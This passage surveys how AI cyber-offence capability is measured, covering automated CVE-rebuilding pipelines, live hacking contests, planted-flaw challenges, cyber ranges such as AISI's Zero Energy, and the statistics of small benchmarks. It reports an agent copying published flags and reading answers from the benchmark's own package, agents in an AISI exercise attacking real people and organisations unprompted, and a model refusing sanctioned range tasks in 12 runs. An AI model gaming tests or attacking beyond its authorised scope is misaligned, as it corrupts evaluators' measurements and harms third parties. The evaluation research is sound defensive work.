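However, a larger sample does not make the conditions equal. Anthropic helped run its own two best-scoring models, and Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions. The full set is also expensive to run. A single pass with GPT-5.5 cost about $31,000, or an average of $34.55 per task.

A few people cannot easily read hundreds of transcripts, so Wang and colleagues had AI agents judge whether each attack used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them by attacking other flaws, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them by attacking other flaws. On 58 transcripts that experts had also labelled, a judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw. For most models the researchers used both judges and settled disagreements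 themselves, but only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's count of 157 flags captured through the intended flaw may be slightly too high.

In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, agents succeeded more often on flaws that people had reported than on those that Google's fuzzers had found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear impact, while many crashes found by fuzzing are hard to exploit. If so, a set drawn mainly from fuzzing archives may underestimate what agents can do with flaws that people report.

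### AI agents that rebuild CVEs

Many CVEs were found without a fuzzer, so no archive holds a ready-made input that triggers them. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with 38,201 entries from a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. Only 4,836 had adequate documentation, and 898 of these had the sanitizer reports that the method needs (ExploitGym also has 898 tasks, by coincidence). For each candidate, one AI agent compiles the old version of the program, another finds or writes a proof of concept, and a third isolates the fix. A managing agent checks their work and sends it back if necessary.

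The compiling agent succeeded in 81.7% of the cases that reached it, the triggering agent in 39.4% and the fixing agent in 69.2%. Multiplying these rates gives 22%, which matches the share of candidates that became the 200 tasks in the finished set. The agents could usually handle the installation but had difficulty producing a working proof of concept. The cost was $0.87 per flaw. Two of the researchers then inspected all 200 tasks, removed fixes revealed in the bug reports and corrected 17 tasks whose patches did not work properly.

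SEC-bench tests whether agents can trigger flaws and patch them. The best agents in 2025 triggered 18.0% and patched 34.0%. Of the benchmark's 200 flaws, 115 are in four projects, so it is less varied than one might expect from its size. It also leaves out any flaw that the agents used to build it could not trigger. The remaining tasks can still be hard, because the building agents could use the original bug report, which often includes a proof of concept, while the agents under test had to write their own proof of concept.

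CVE-Genie, the system that Ullah and colleagues built, can also handle flaws that sanitizers cannot detect. One of its examples is a flaw in the Python package sqlparse that lets an attacker crash a program. The system downloads the last vulnerable version and collects the advisory and the patch. One agent summarises this material, another works out what a finished installation should look like, and a third installs the software while a critic agent checks the logs. Further agents write an exploit and a verifier, which is a grader made for that one flaw.

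CVE-Genie rebuilt 428 of 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The rebuilt CVEs cover 267 projects, 22 programming languages and 141 CWE categories, compared with eight categories in CVE-Bench. Testers can use them to measure an AI's ability to trigger or exploit vulnerabilities, depending on what the verifier checks.

CVE-Factory, from Luo and colleagues, goes further and produces a complete test package with a description, an environment, tests and a reference fix. It divides the work into six stages:

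1. An agent collects technical details from the CVE entry and the pages it links to.
2. Another agent writes the task description, the tests and the reference fix.
3. A builder agent sets up the vulnerable software.
4. A script confirms that the program works and that the flaw is present. If either check fails, an agent repairs the environment.
5. A script applies the fix and confirms that the flaw has gone and the program still works.
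6. A final agent reviews the whole package, looking for faked components and leaked answers, before a script runs all the checks again.

The builder agent cannot see the tests or the fix, since it might otherwise construct an imitation that produces the results the tests expect without containing the real program. The division into stages also seems to matter. Of 31 CVEs from 2025, CVE-Factory rebuilt 28 (90.3%), CVE-Genie rebuilt 15 (48.4%), and a single agent working alone rebuilt none. Merging the first three stages reduced CVE-Factory's success rate to 71.0%, and merging the last three reduced it to 58.1%. These are the developers' own measurements on a small sample, but CVE-Factory's lead over CVE-Genie is unlikely to be due to chance.

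CVE-Factory takes an average of 48 minutes per CVE. Luo and colleagues report that 20 copies running in parallel rebuilt 215 CVEs in under five hours, although at 48 minutes each this would have taken almost nine. Even at the slower rate, eight copies running continuously could attempt all 7,152 December entries within the month.

Not all of these vulnerabilities could become usable tasks. Luo and colleagues chose their 554 candidates partly because a proof of concept, an exploit or a patch was already public, and human reviewers still rejected over a third of the tasks the system reported as successful. If a reviewer needed only half an hour per task, checking 7,152 tasks a month would take about 22 people. That is far fewer than the 220 to 1,070 needed to build the tasks by hand, but it is still a sizable permanent staff.

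Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to create LiveCVEBench, which they keep updating as new CVEs appear. The first release has 190 tasks in 14 programming languages, and about a tenth involve AI tools, which older sets don't cover. The agent reads a complaint written as if by a user and has to repair the software. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 42.3%, and nearly every model did worse on CVEs published after the model was released.

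LiveCVEBench tests patching, so it measures offensive ability only indirectly. An agent that traces a vague complaint to the faulty code has a skill that attackers also need, but the benchmark never requires it to carry out an attack. Each package includes a test that detects the flaw, so someone could adapt the tasks to measure whether agents can trigger or exploit it, but the published scores measure neither.

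Cheap tasks can also be used for training. Luo and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on more than 1,000 rebuilt CVEs and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the recordings. Qwen's score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, slightly above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain reflected general improvement, since its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, also rose, from 12.5% to 28.8%. But the much larger gain on LiveCVEBench suggests that practice on similar tasks helps a great deal. A developer who trains on a pipeline's tasks may therefore beat an equally able rival on that pipeline's test, even if none of the training tasks appear in the test.

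### Live contests and planted flaws

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a puzzle that nobody has published yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) therefore enters AI agents in hacking contests that are still in progress. A separate account for each agent would distort the contest's rankings, but in a shared account the agents could see which puzzles the others had solved. To avoid both problems, CTFusion places a program between the agents and the contest. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct answer to each puzzle, so the organisers see a single team.

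The same researchers tested an agent on the old puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. It solved 12.6% of them without web search and 24.1% with it. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag. For one puzzle, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it.

In five live contests in 2025, six combinations of agent and model solved an average of 6.3% of the puzzles, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Contamination and difficulty may each explain some of the difference, but Lee, Bae and Yun say they cannot separate the two. The models were already old when the paper appeared, so the gap is more informative than the scores.

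Contest puzzles mostly test exploiting vulnerabilities, mixed with other skills such as cryptography and forensics. They are plentiful, with 192 online contests between January and August 2025, but solutions soon appear online, so next year's models will need different puzzles. Contests also end too soon for researchers to repeat their runs often enough to estimate how much chance affects the results.

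Organisers can also write new flaws and plant them in real software. The US defence research agency DARPA did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. As *SoK* (2026) explains, teams had to build systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. For the final, DARPA planted 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), but these totals do not show what any single system could do. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each successful task cost about $152.

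The challenge tested finding, triggering and patching flaws. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* describes scoring rules that favoured fast patches and accurate reports and gave no credit for gaining control of a machine. Planting flaws gives the testers a complete list of answers that no model can have seen. But someone has to invent each flaw and hide it convincingly, which restores some of the labour that automation was meant to save, and the flaws may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. A collection of planted flaws can also soon become outdated, as happened with DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. Ullah and colleagues attribute this to the collection's small size and simple bugs.

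The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, including one that the software's maintainers discovered and patched at the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for these real flaws. The systems missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws, but DARPA could not calculate how many real ones they missed, because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contain.

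## The case for testing on real systems with no known answer

Hand-built and automated sets are both limited to flaws that somebody knew about before the test began. Supporters of the third view argue that such sets test an AI system on past discoveries, however often the builders refresh them. They would give the system a real or realistic target and a goal, let it look for its own way in, and grade it on how far it gets.

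The argument for testing on real systems starts from the risk that the tests are supposed to measure. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. An exploit for an old CVE is only indirect evidence of either ability, since the model may have remembered or adapted a published attack.

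### Newly found flaws as evidence

The simplest way to use unknown flaws is to count how many an AI system finds. Wang, Shi and colleagues reported 34 from their work on CyberGym. Agents found some during the benchmark, when their input crashed the repaired version of a program as well as the old one. They found others when the researchers ran them on current software. In both cases a crash in the latest version showed that the flaw was still there, and the researchers removed duplicates by hand.

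AI companies run similar searches. Google announced in August 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had found 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. The agent reproduced each flaw, and a person checked the report before Google sent it to the software's maintainers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, so the confirmation came from outside Anthropic. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of their research platform, and fixed several real problems as a result.

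One confirmed discovery shows that a model can find unknown flaws, at least with the help it had. Counts of discoveries are much less useful for comparing models, because the searches covered different software with different amounts of computing and human effort, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also points out that finding a flaw is not enough to attack a system. The faulty code may not run in a normal installation, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything an attacker wants.

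### FrontierCyber

Irregular, a security company whose business is testing AI models, has tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and evaluated Claude models with Anthropic. It stands to gain if developers decide that public benchmarks are no longer adequate. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, the company spent six months building FrontierCyber and released the design in June 2026. FrontierCyber is meant to make open-ended attacks comparable by fixing everything about a test except the route to the goal.

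The targets include phones, routers, databases and programs that process images or spreadsheets. Irregular runs them in its own laboratory, plants no flaws in them and keeps their normal defences wherever it can. For each challenge, it sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. In one phone challenge, the agent controls an ordinary app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the Downloads folder. Models that attempted it surveyed the phone's system components, chose a few that might have access to the file, and studied their code for a way to misuse that access. In another, the agent can only send the phone a text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

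Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular estimates its difficulty as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The estimate depends on the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how closely people have already examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack will probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, Irregular starts with the most similar ordinary software, such as a browser, and adjusts the estimate for the device, the route in and the goal. After the runs, it checks the estimates against the models' results.

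To prove a full success, the agent must retrieve a flag. Irregular also plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate access to the list of other installed apps, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits through an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Programs do as much of the grading as they can, and experts interpret the rest with help from an AI grader calibrated against their judgments. The markers are less dependable than the 16 steps in ExploitBench, because Lee and Brumley knew which flaw the agent would attack, while Irregular has to guess where an agent might go. An agent that takes an unexpected route may make progress without touching a marker.

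Software updates and new disclosures keep changing how hard these challenges are. Irregular therefore ties each result to a dated snapshot, which specifies the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. It regards two models as comparable only if they attempted the same snapshot at the same time, because a flaw unknown in June may be public by September.

Once an agent finds a new flaw, that flaw may also stop being useful for testing discovery. Irregular reports new flaws to the companies responsible, which can then fix and publish them. If Irregular installs the fixed version, the agent's route no longer works, and if it keeps the old version, the challenge tests a known flaw. FrontierCyber already includes some old versions with known flaws, which Irregular marks separately because they measure exploitation rather than discovery.

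### When a target may have no way in

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Their success rates varied by band:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on either. Chance may explain some of this if the bands are small, but if the difficulty estimates were accurate, solve rates should usually fall as difficulty rises. Irregular cautions that the estimate for any single challenge may be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite, but the problem appears across the whole suite. A reader can therefore infer little from the label "Hard" about what a model that solved 39% of those challenges can do.

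The zeros in the Elite band are also difficult to interpret. As in ExploitGym, some tasks may be impossible because the target has no flaw that any agent could exploit from the given starting point. If a share *q* of the targets can be broken within the limits of the test, and a model breaks a share *s* of those, its score is *q* × *s*. A model could therefore score 15% by breaking 15% of the targets when all of them are breakable, or by breaking half of the breakable targets when only 30% are breakable.

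This problem affects comparisons between models less. If two models attempt the same targets, *q* is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio, so Astra solved about 2.5 times as many breakable targets as Sol, whatever *q* is. Astra's 86 successes also set a minimum for *q*, because they show that at least 38% of the targets were breakable. A later model may raise that minimum.

Irregular's own rule requires it to run both models at the same time. It used the same snapshot for both but does not state that it followed this rule. A delay could have made the test easier for Astra, but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison with the previous generation was less clear-cut. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 also found the most severe flaws identified in Sol's evaluation, and Sol cost about as much per success or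 slightly more. A report that listed only Sol's discoveries would have made them look like a new ability.

The 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 new flaws, since some challenges can be solved with a known flaw. Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries in general terms and does not say how many there were in total. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular reproduced it in several release lines, including the latest. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw. The third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

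Irregular withholds the technical details because the flaws may still exist in systems people use. This is sensible, but until the suppliers publish fixes, outsiders can't check the findings and have to rely on a company that ran the evaluation together with the model's developer.

### Attacks that cross a network

Breaking into one program is often only the start of an attack. An intruder may use a website to get into a company's network, find a password there and use it to reach a more valuable machine. Security teams practise for this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an open collection of test environments that other researchers can download and run.

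One part of the collection is 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Of these flaws, 56 were public, 18 were previously unknown and the researchers reported them to the developers before including them, and 36 were planted. The other part is eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Six experienced security experts helped build the collection, so this test also depends on manual work. The builders have a list of answers, but in the basic version the agent gets only a web address or the address of a network entry point.

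For the web flaws, the grader first checks whether the attack had an effect, such as letting the agent read a random string from the database. It then checks that the agent attacked the page on the builders' list, so the agent can't get credit for a different flaw of the same type, as it could in CVE-Bench. In the networks, the agent leaves a marker file on each machine it takes over. Some of these files must go in a folder that requires administrator rights.

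Liu and colleagues gave six systems three attempts at each task, with a limit of two hours per attempt:

| System | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any of three attempts | Network tasks, average | Network tasks, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
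| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue. Results also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web flaws across three attempts, but it found 14 of them in only one attempt, so a single run would be a poor measure of its ability.

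With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5's average rose to 33.0% on the web flaws and 46.3% on the network tasks. The web hints named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right place to attack, and a one-day test largely removes that difficulty. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

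The networks also revealed a weakness that tests on individual flaws would miss. In one task, the agent had to break into a company wiki, find login details there for the code repository, read the source code of another application and exploit a new flaw in it. None of the six systems completed the task. After taking over the wiki, they did not search it systematically for passwords and other useful information. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised attack tool, failed in the same way.

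The agents reported valid flaws in real software that were not among the 110 on the answer list. Some were already public, but others were new, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues confirmed the new flaws by hand and reported them separately from the scores. An agent that found only unlisted flaws would have scored zero, so the scores understate what the agents found. Crediting unlisted flaws would be fairer, but an expert would have to examine every claim.

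### AISI's ranges

AISI built its first ranges with a known solution. Experts arranged flaws along a planned route, and the agent started with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the range's ordinary computers, so the failure is not evidence that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems.

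AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to explain that way. In July, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken a narrow lead over Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, and that both models were close to completing the whole attack.

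Neither range had active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for triggering security alerts. AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. In response, AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists defences including encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines, and a separate workstation for administrators. The network has no planted route through it. The agent starts without login details and has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research division's Windows machines.

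AISI published the first results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. The new range separated models that the old one could no longer separate well. On it, the two successful models differed only in speed and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

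Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Even experts who design every part of a network can misjudge its difficulty when they do not know how an agent will attack it.

The builders of a test network can also overlook a way in. An error in the router's settings let the models contact protected internal machines without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models unintentionally began "from a position of assumped compromise". Real networks have misconfigured routers too, so the successes still count as evidence of ability, but they do not show whether the models could have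 got past the outer defences. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

Irregular had found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result because Zero Energy was not hardened in every respect. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and no person or AI system was monitoring the network for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results were no proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones.

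Repeating the test shows how reliably a model can break into this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But 12 successes on one network are weak evidence of how the model would do on another, and testing many networks would be expensive. At the median cost and time per run, 12 runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $5,100 and take over 500 hours if AISI ran them one after another.

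Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that agents under test also attacked real people and organisations during an AISI exercise in 2026. Open-ended tests therefore need extra isolation and supervision, which makes them more expensive to run safely. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet, which made the test safer but less realistic, because most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage logins and security, and a disconnected network cannot use them.

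## What a sample of known flaws says about the rest

Testers run a model on a few dozen known flaws to estimate how it would do on others. The estimate can be wrong by chance, because the set may happen to contain unusually easy flaws or none of some uncommon type. It can also be wrong because the builders' rules exclude whole types of flaw. A larger set reduces the error due to chance, but it still won't include flaws in closed-source software if the rules exclude them.

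### Sampling error

On CVE-Bench without descriptions, and on BountyBench's task of finding flaws, the best early agents succeeded on about five of 40 flaws, or 12.5%. The textbook 95% range for such a score is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks, which here gives 2.3% to 22.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. When they simulated 100-task tests with known true success rates, the 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. Eight of the nine models in ExploitBench never ran their own code on any of the 41 flaws, and the formula would put their true success rate at exactly zero, with no margin of error.

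Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the score. Solving for the true rate gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

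where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Five successes in 40 give 5.5% to 26%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely is almost the same. No successes in 41 give 0% to 8.6%, so a model that scored zero on ExploitBench's last step might still succeed on about one such flaw in 12. A success rate of 12.5% on 1,507 tasks, the size of CyberGym, gives about 11% to 14%.

That last range is too narrow because it assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten of CyberGym's 188 projects supply 564 of its tasks, and one collection of programming tools, GNU Binutils, supplies 103. An agent that can produce the right kind of input file for one task will probably do well on others from the same project, so each further task adds less information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by measuring how strongly results on tasks from the same group are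 correlated. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

If any two tasks from the same project have the same correlation ρ, the correction amounts to replacing *n* with *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Here *m* is the average size of the project that a randomly chosen task belongs to, which is about 32.5 in CyberGym. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,507 tasks would count as about 363 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 9.5% to 16%. If ρ were 1, meaning that an AI solved either all of a project's tasks or none, they would count as only 46. The real correlation is presumably much closer to 0.1 than to 1. CVE-Bench has the same problem on a smaller scale, since 11 of its 40 flaws are in WordPress or its plugins. With ρ at 0.1, its 40 tasks would count as about 31. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction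 is unreliable for small sets, and they suggest a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

Miller splits the variance of a score into one part that comes from the choice of tasks and another that comes from the model's inconsistency on each task. Running each task several times reduces only the second part. In his example, where success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, averaging over repeated attempts removes at most two-thirds of the variance. With 40 tasks, that would reduce the margin of error from about 15 percentage points to about 9, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

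All these formulas treat the tasks as a random sample from some larger population, but no major set of vulnerabilities was drawn that way. CVE-Bench contains every flaw from a six-week period that passed its builders' filters, so it has no sampling error for that period. Its interval is meaningful only if those six weeks resemble other periods, and even then it covers only flaws that would have passed the same filters. The interval is best treated as the minimum uncertainty about the score.

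### Types that a random sample misses

If a type of flaw makes up a share *q* of all real flaws, a random sample of *n* flaws will miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a type that makes up 2% of flaws and a sample of 40, this is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If 50 types each made up 2%, a sample of 40 would miss about 22 of them on average. Builders would need 149 flaws to have a 95% chance of including a given one of these types.

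Including a type of flaw in a test set is also much easier than measuring a model's ability on it. With only one flaw of a type, the score can only be 0% or 100%. Estimating a success rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 flaws of the same type. If that type makes up 2% of all flaws, a random sample would need about 4,800 flaws to contain that many. Choosing flaws type by type requires fewer. Luo and colleagues did something like this when they selected candidates for LiveCVEBench, giving priority to 25 especially dangerous weakness types and limiting the number of flaws from any one project or type, which left room for rarer ones. The resulting mix no longer matches the mix in the CVE catalogue.

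Builders rarely know *q* for a type they have not seen, but they can estimate the combined probability of all the unseen types. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types that occur exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample, which approximates the probability that the next flaw will be of a new type. This works because, if one flaw is removed from the sample at random, the chance that no others of its type remain is exactly the share of flaws that are the only ones of their type. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to see. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how the estimate can put an upper bound on the chance that the next input in fuzzing will reveal an error when none has appeared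 so far.

The published labels for CVE-Bench and CyberGym are detailed enough to calculate the estimate in two ways for each:

| Set | Flaws grouped by | Groups | Groups with one flaw | Estimated chance that the next flaw belongs to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (40 flaws) | Kind of application | 10 | 3 | 7.5% |
| CVE-Bench (40 flaws) | Application | 26 | 22 | 55% |
| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | Kind of crash | 28 | 1 | 0.07% |
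| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | Project | 188 | 51 | 3.4% |

CVE-Bench looks fairly complete when its flaws are grouped by broad kind of application, such as e-commerce or mail servers, but very incomplete when they are grouped by individual application. Zhu and colleagues drew up the ten broad kinds to describe the flaws they already had, which makes the 7.5% figure for kinds look better than it should. The 55% figure for individual applications may be too low, because it counts WordPress and all its plugins as one application. The right grouping depends on how well a model's skill at attacking one application carries over to others. If a model that can attack one payroll system can usually attack another, leaving one out matters little.

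The estimate also needs a roughly random sample, so it would make no sense for LiveCVEBench, which limits the number of tasks per project. Its 190 tasks come from 153 projects, so at least 116 of them must be the only task from their project. That would give an estimate of at least 61%, but many of those 116 are the only task from their project because of the limit.

### What the filters keep out

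CyberGym's estimate of 0.07% for new kinds of crash may suggest that hardly anything is missing, yet the set contains no SQL injection and no missing permission checks. The estimate concerns the next flaw from the same source, and a fuzzer that looks for memory errors will not supply either of these. The table shows which kinds of flaw three of the main sets include:

| Kind of flaw or target | CVE-Bench | CyberGym | LiveCVEBench |
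|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source software | No | No | No |
| Flaws that occur only on Windows | No | No | No |
| Device firmware, as in routers or cameras | No | No | No |
| Mistakes in an organisation's cloud settings | No | No | No |
| Logic flaws, such as a missing permission check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks that combine flaws from several CVE entries | No | No | No |

Several of these gaps exist because builders need software that they can legally copy, install in a container and give to other researchers. Luo and colleagues gave lower scores to candidates that needed special hardware or proprietary software, then had a language model discard whatever would not run in a Linux container. The cloud settings are missing because the CVE catalogue records weaknesses in products. A company that accidentally makes its stored files public has a serious security problem but generally no CVE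 entry.

Attacks that combine several flaws are missing because each task is built around one CVE. The closest example in CVE-Bench is a flaw in D-Tale, a program for viewing data, whose single entry describes how to bypass the login and then run code. Zhuo and colleagues noted in early 2026 that benchmarks also left out command and control, in which an intruder directs machines they have already taken over. Open-ended tests have since filled some of the gaps. FrontierCyber includes phones and routers, AGENTCYBERRANGE requires attacks that cross a network, and Zero Energy includes Windows machines. But these tests have far fewer targets, and their results can't simply be added to a score on known flaws.

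Software that a company writes for its own use rarely appears in a public catalogue either. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built a set from flaws that their employer, Airbnb, had confirmed and fixed in its own code. They argue that public benchmarks cannot show how a model handles the flaws that dominate such code, such as a gap in a company's own permission system. Their tests cover reviewing code, not attacking it, and Airbnb's flaws may differ from another company's. But an intruder who gets past a large company's public website will often encounter this kind of software.

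Some selection changes the proportions of flaw types in a set without removing any type. When Luo and colleagues had their agents rebuild 554 recent CVEs, they obtained usable tasks for 65.3% of the flaws involving JavaScript but only 46.1% of those involving shell scripts, which often depend on parts of the operating system that are hard to reproduce in a container. If the candidates had been split equally between the two, JavaScript would have made up 59% of the finished tasks and shell scripts 41%. A reader looking only for missing types would not notice this shift.

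A strict filter can leave a model's overall success rate very uncertain. Let *f* be the share of real flaws that could pass the filter, and *s* the model's success rate on them. Its success rate on all flaws lies between *f* × *s*, if it fails on all the others, and *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*), if it succeeds on all of them. If 30% of flaws could pass and the model exploits 60% of those, its overall rate could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. A thousand more tasks of the same kind would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 70 percentage points wide. To narrow it, builders have to test some of the excluded flaws or give a good reason to think that models would exploit them at about the same rate.

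### Reweighting a score

If a set contains every important type of flaw but in the wrong proportions, a tester can correct the score. For example, a model that exploits 80% of type A flaws and 20% of type B would score 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%, on a set with 70% type A and 30% type B. If real flaws are 30% type A and 70% type B, its success rate on them is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%. A tester who published the rate for each type, instead of only the overall score, would let readers calculate the result for whatever mix they face.

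The correction makes the result less precise because it gives more weight to the types with the fewest tasks. In a set of 40 flaws, 28 of type A and 12 of type B, it raises the margin of error from about 12 percentage points to about 16. It also cannot account for a type with no tasks, because that type has no success rate to weight.

The tester must also decide what the real proportions are. Memory errors, which Wang and colleagues chose for CyberGym, make up most of the severe flaws at some large software companies. But PHP was the most common language among the candidates that Luo and colleagues took from the CVE catalogue, largely because of WordPress plugins, and PHP code seldom has such errors. A browser maker and a company that hosts small websites should therefore use different weights. Weights based on the number of catalogue entries would also differ from weights based on the flaws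 that attackers use, and both change over time.

Wang and colleagues tried a limited form of reweighting by resampling CyberGym to give projects and crash types more equal shares. Their conclusions about the models stayed the same, which is good evidence that Binutils and a few other large projects do not drive the results. The test cannot show what would happen if the set included web applications, because resampling only draws on tasks already in the set.

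### Flaws that nobody has reported

Even a random sample of the CVE catalogue would represent only the flaws that someone has found and reported, and what people find depends partly on how they search. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri drew on Airbnb's reports from bounty hunters, hired testers and the company's own engineers, and found that permission flaws were heavily over-represented. They attribute this to how those three groups find flaws, and adjusted their sample accordingly, though they admit that they chose the proportions partly by judgement.

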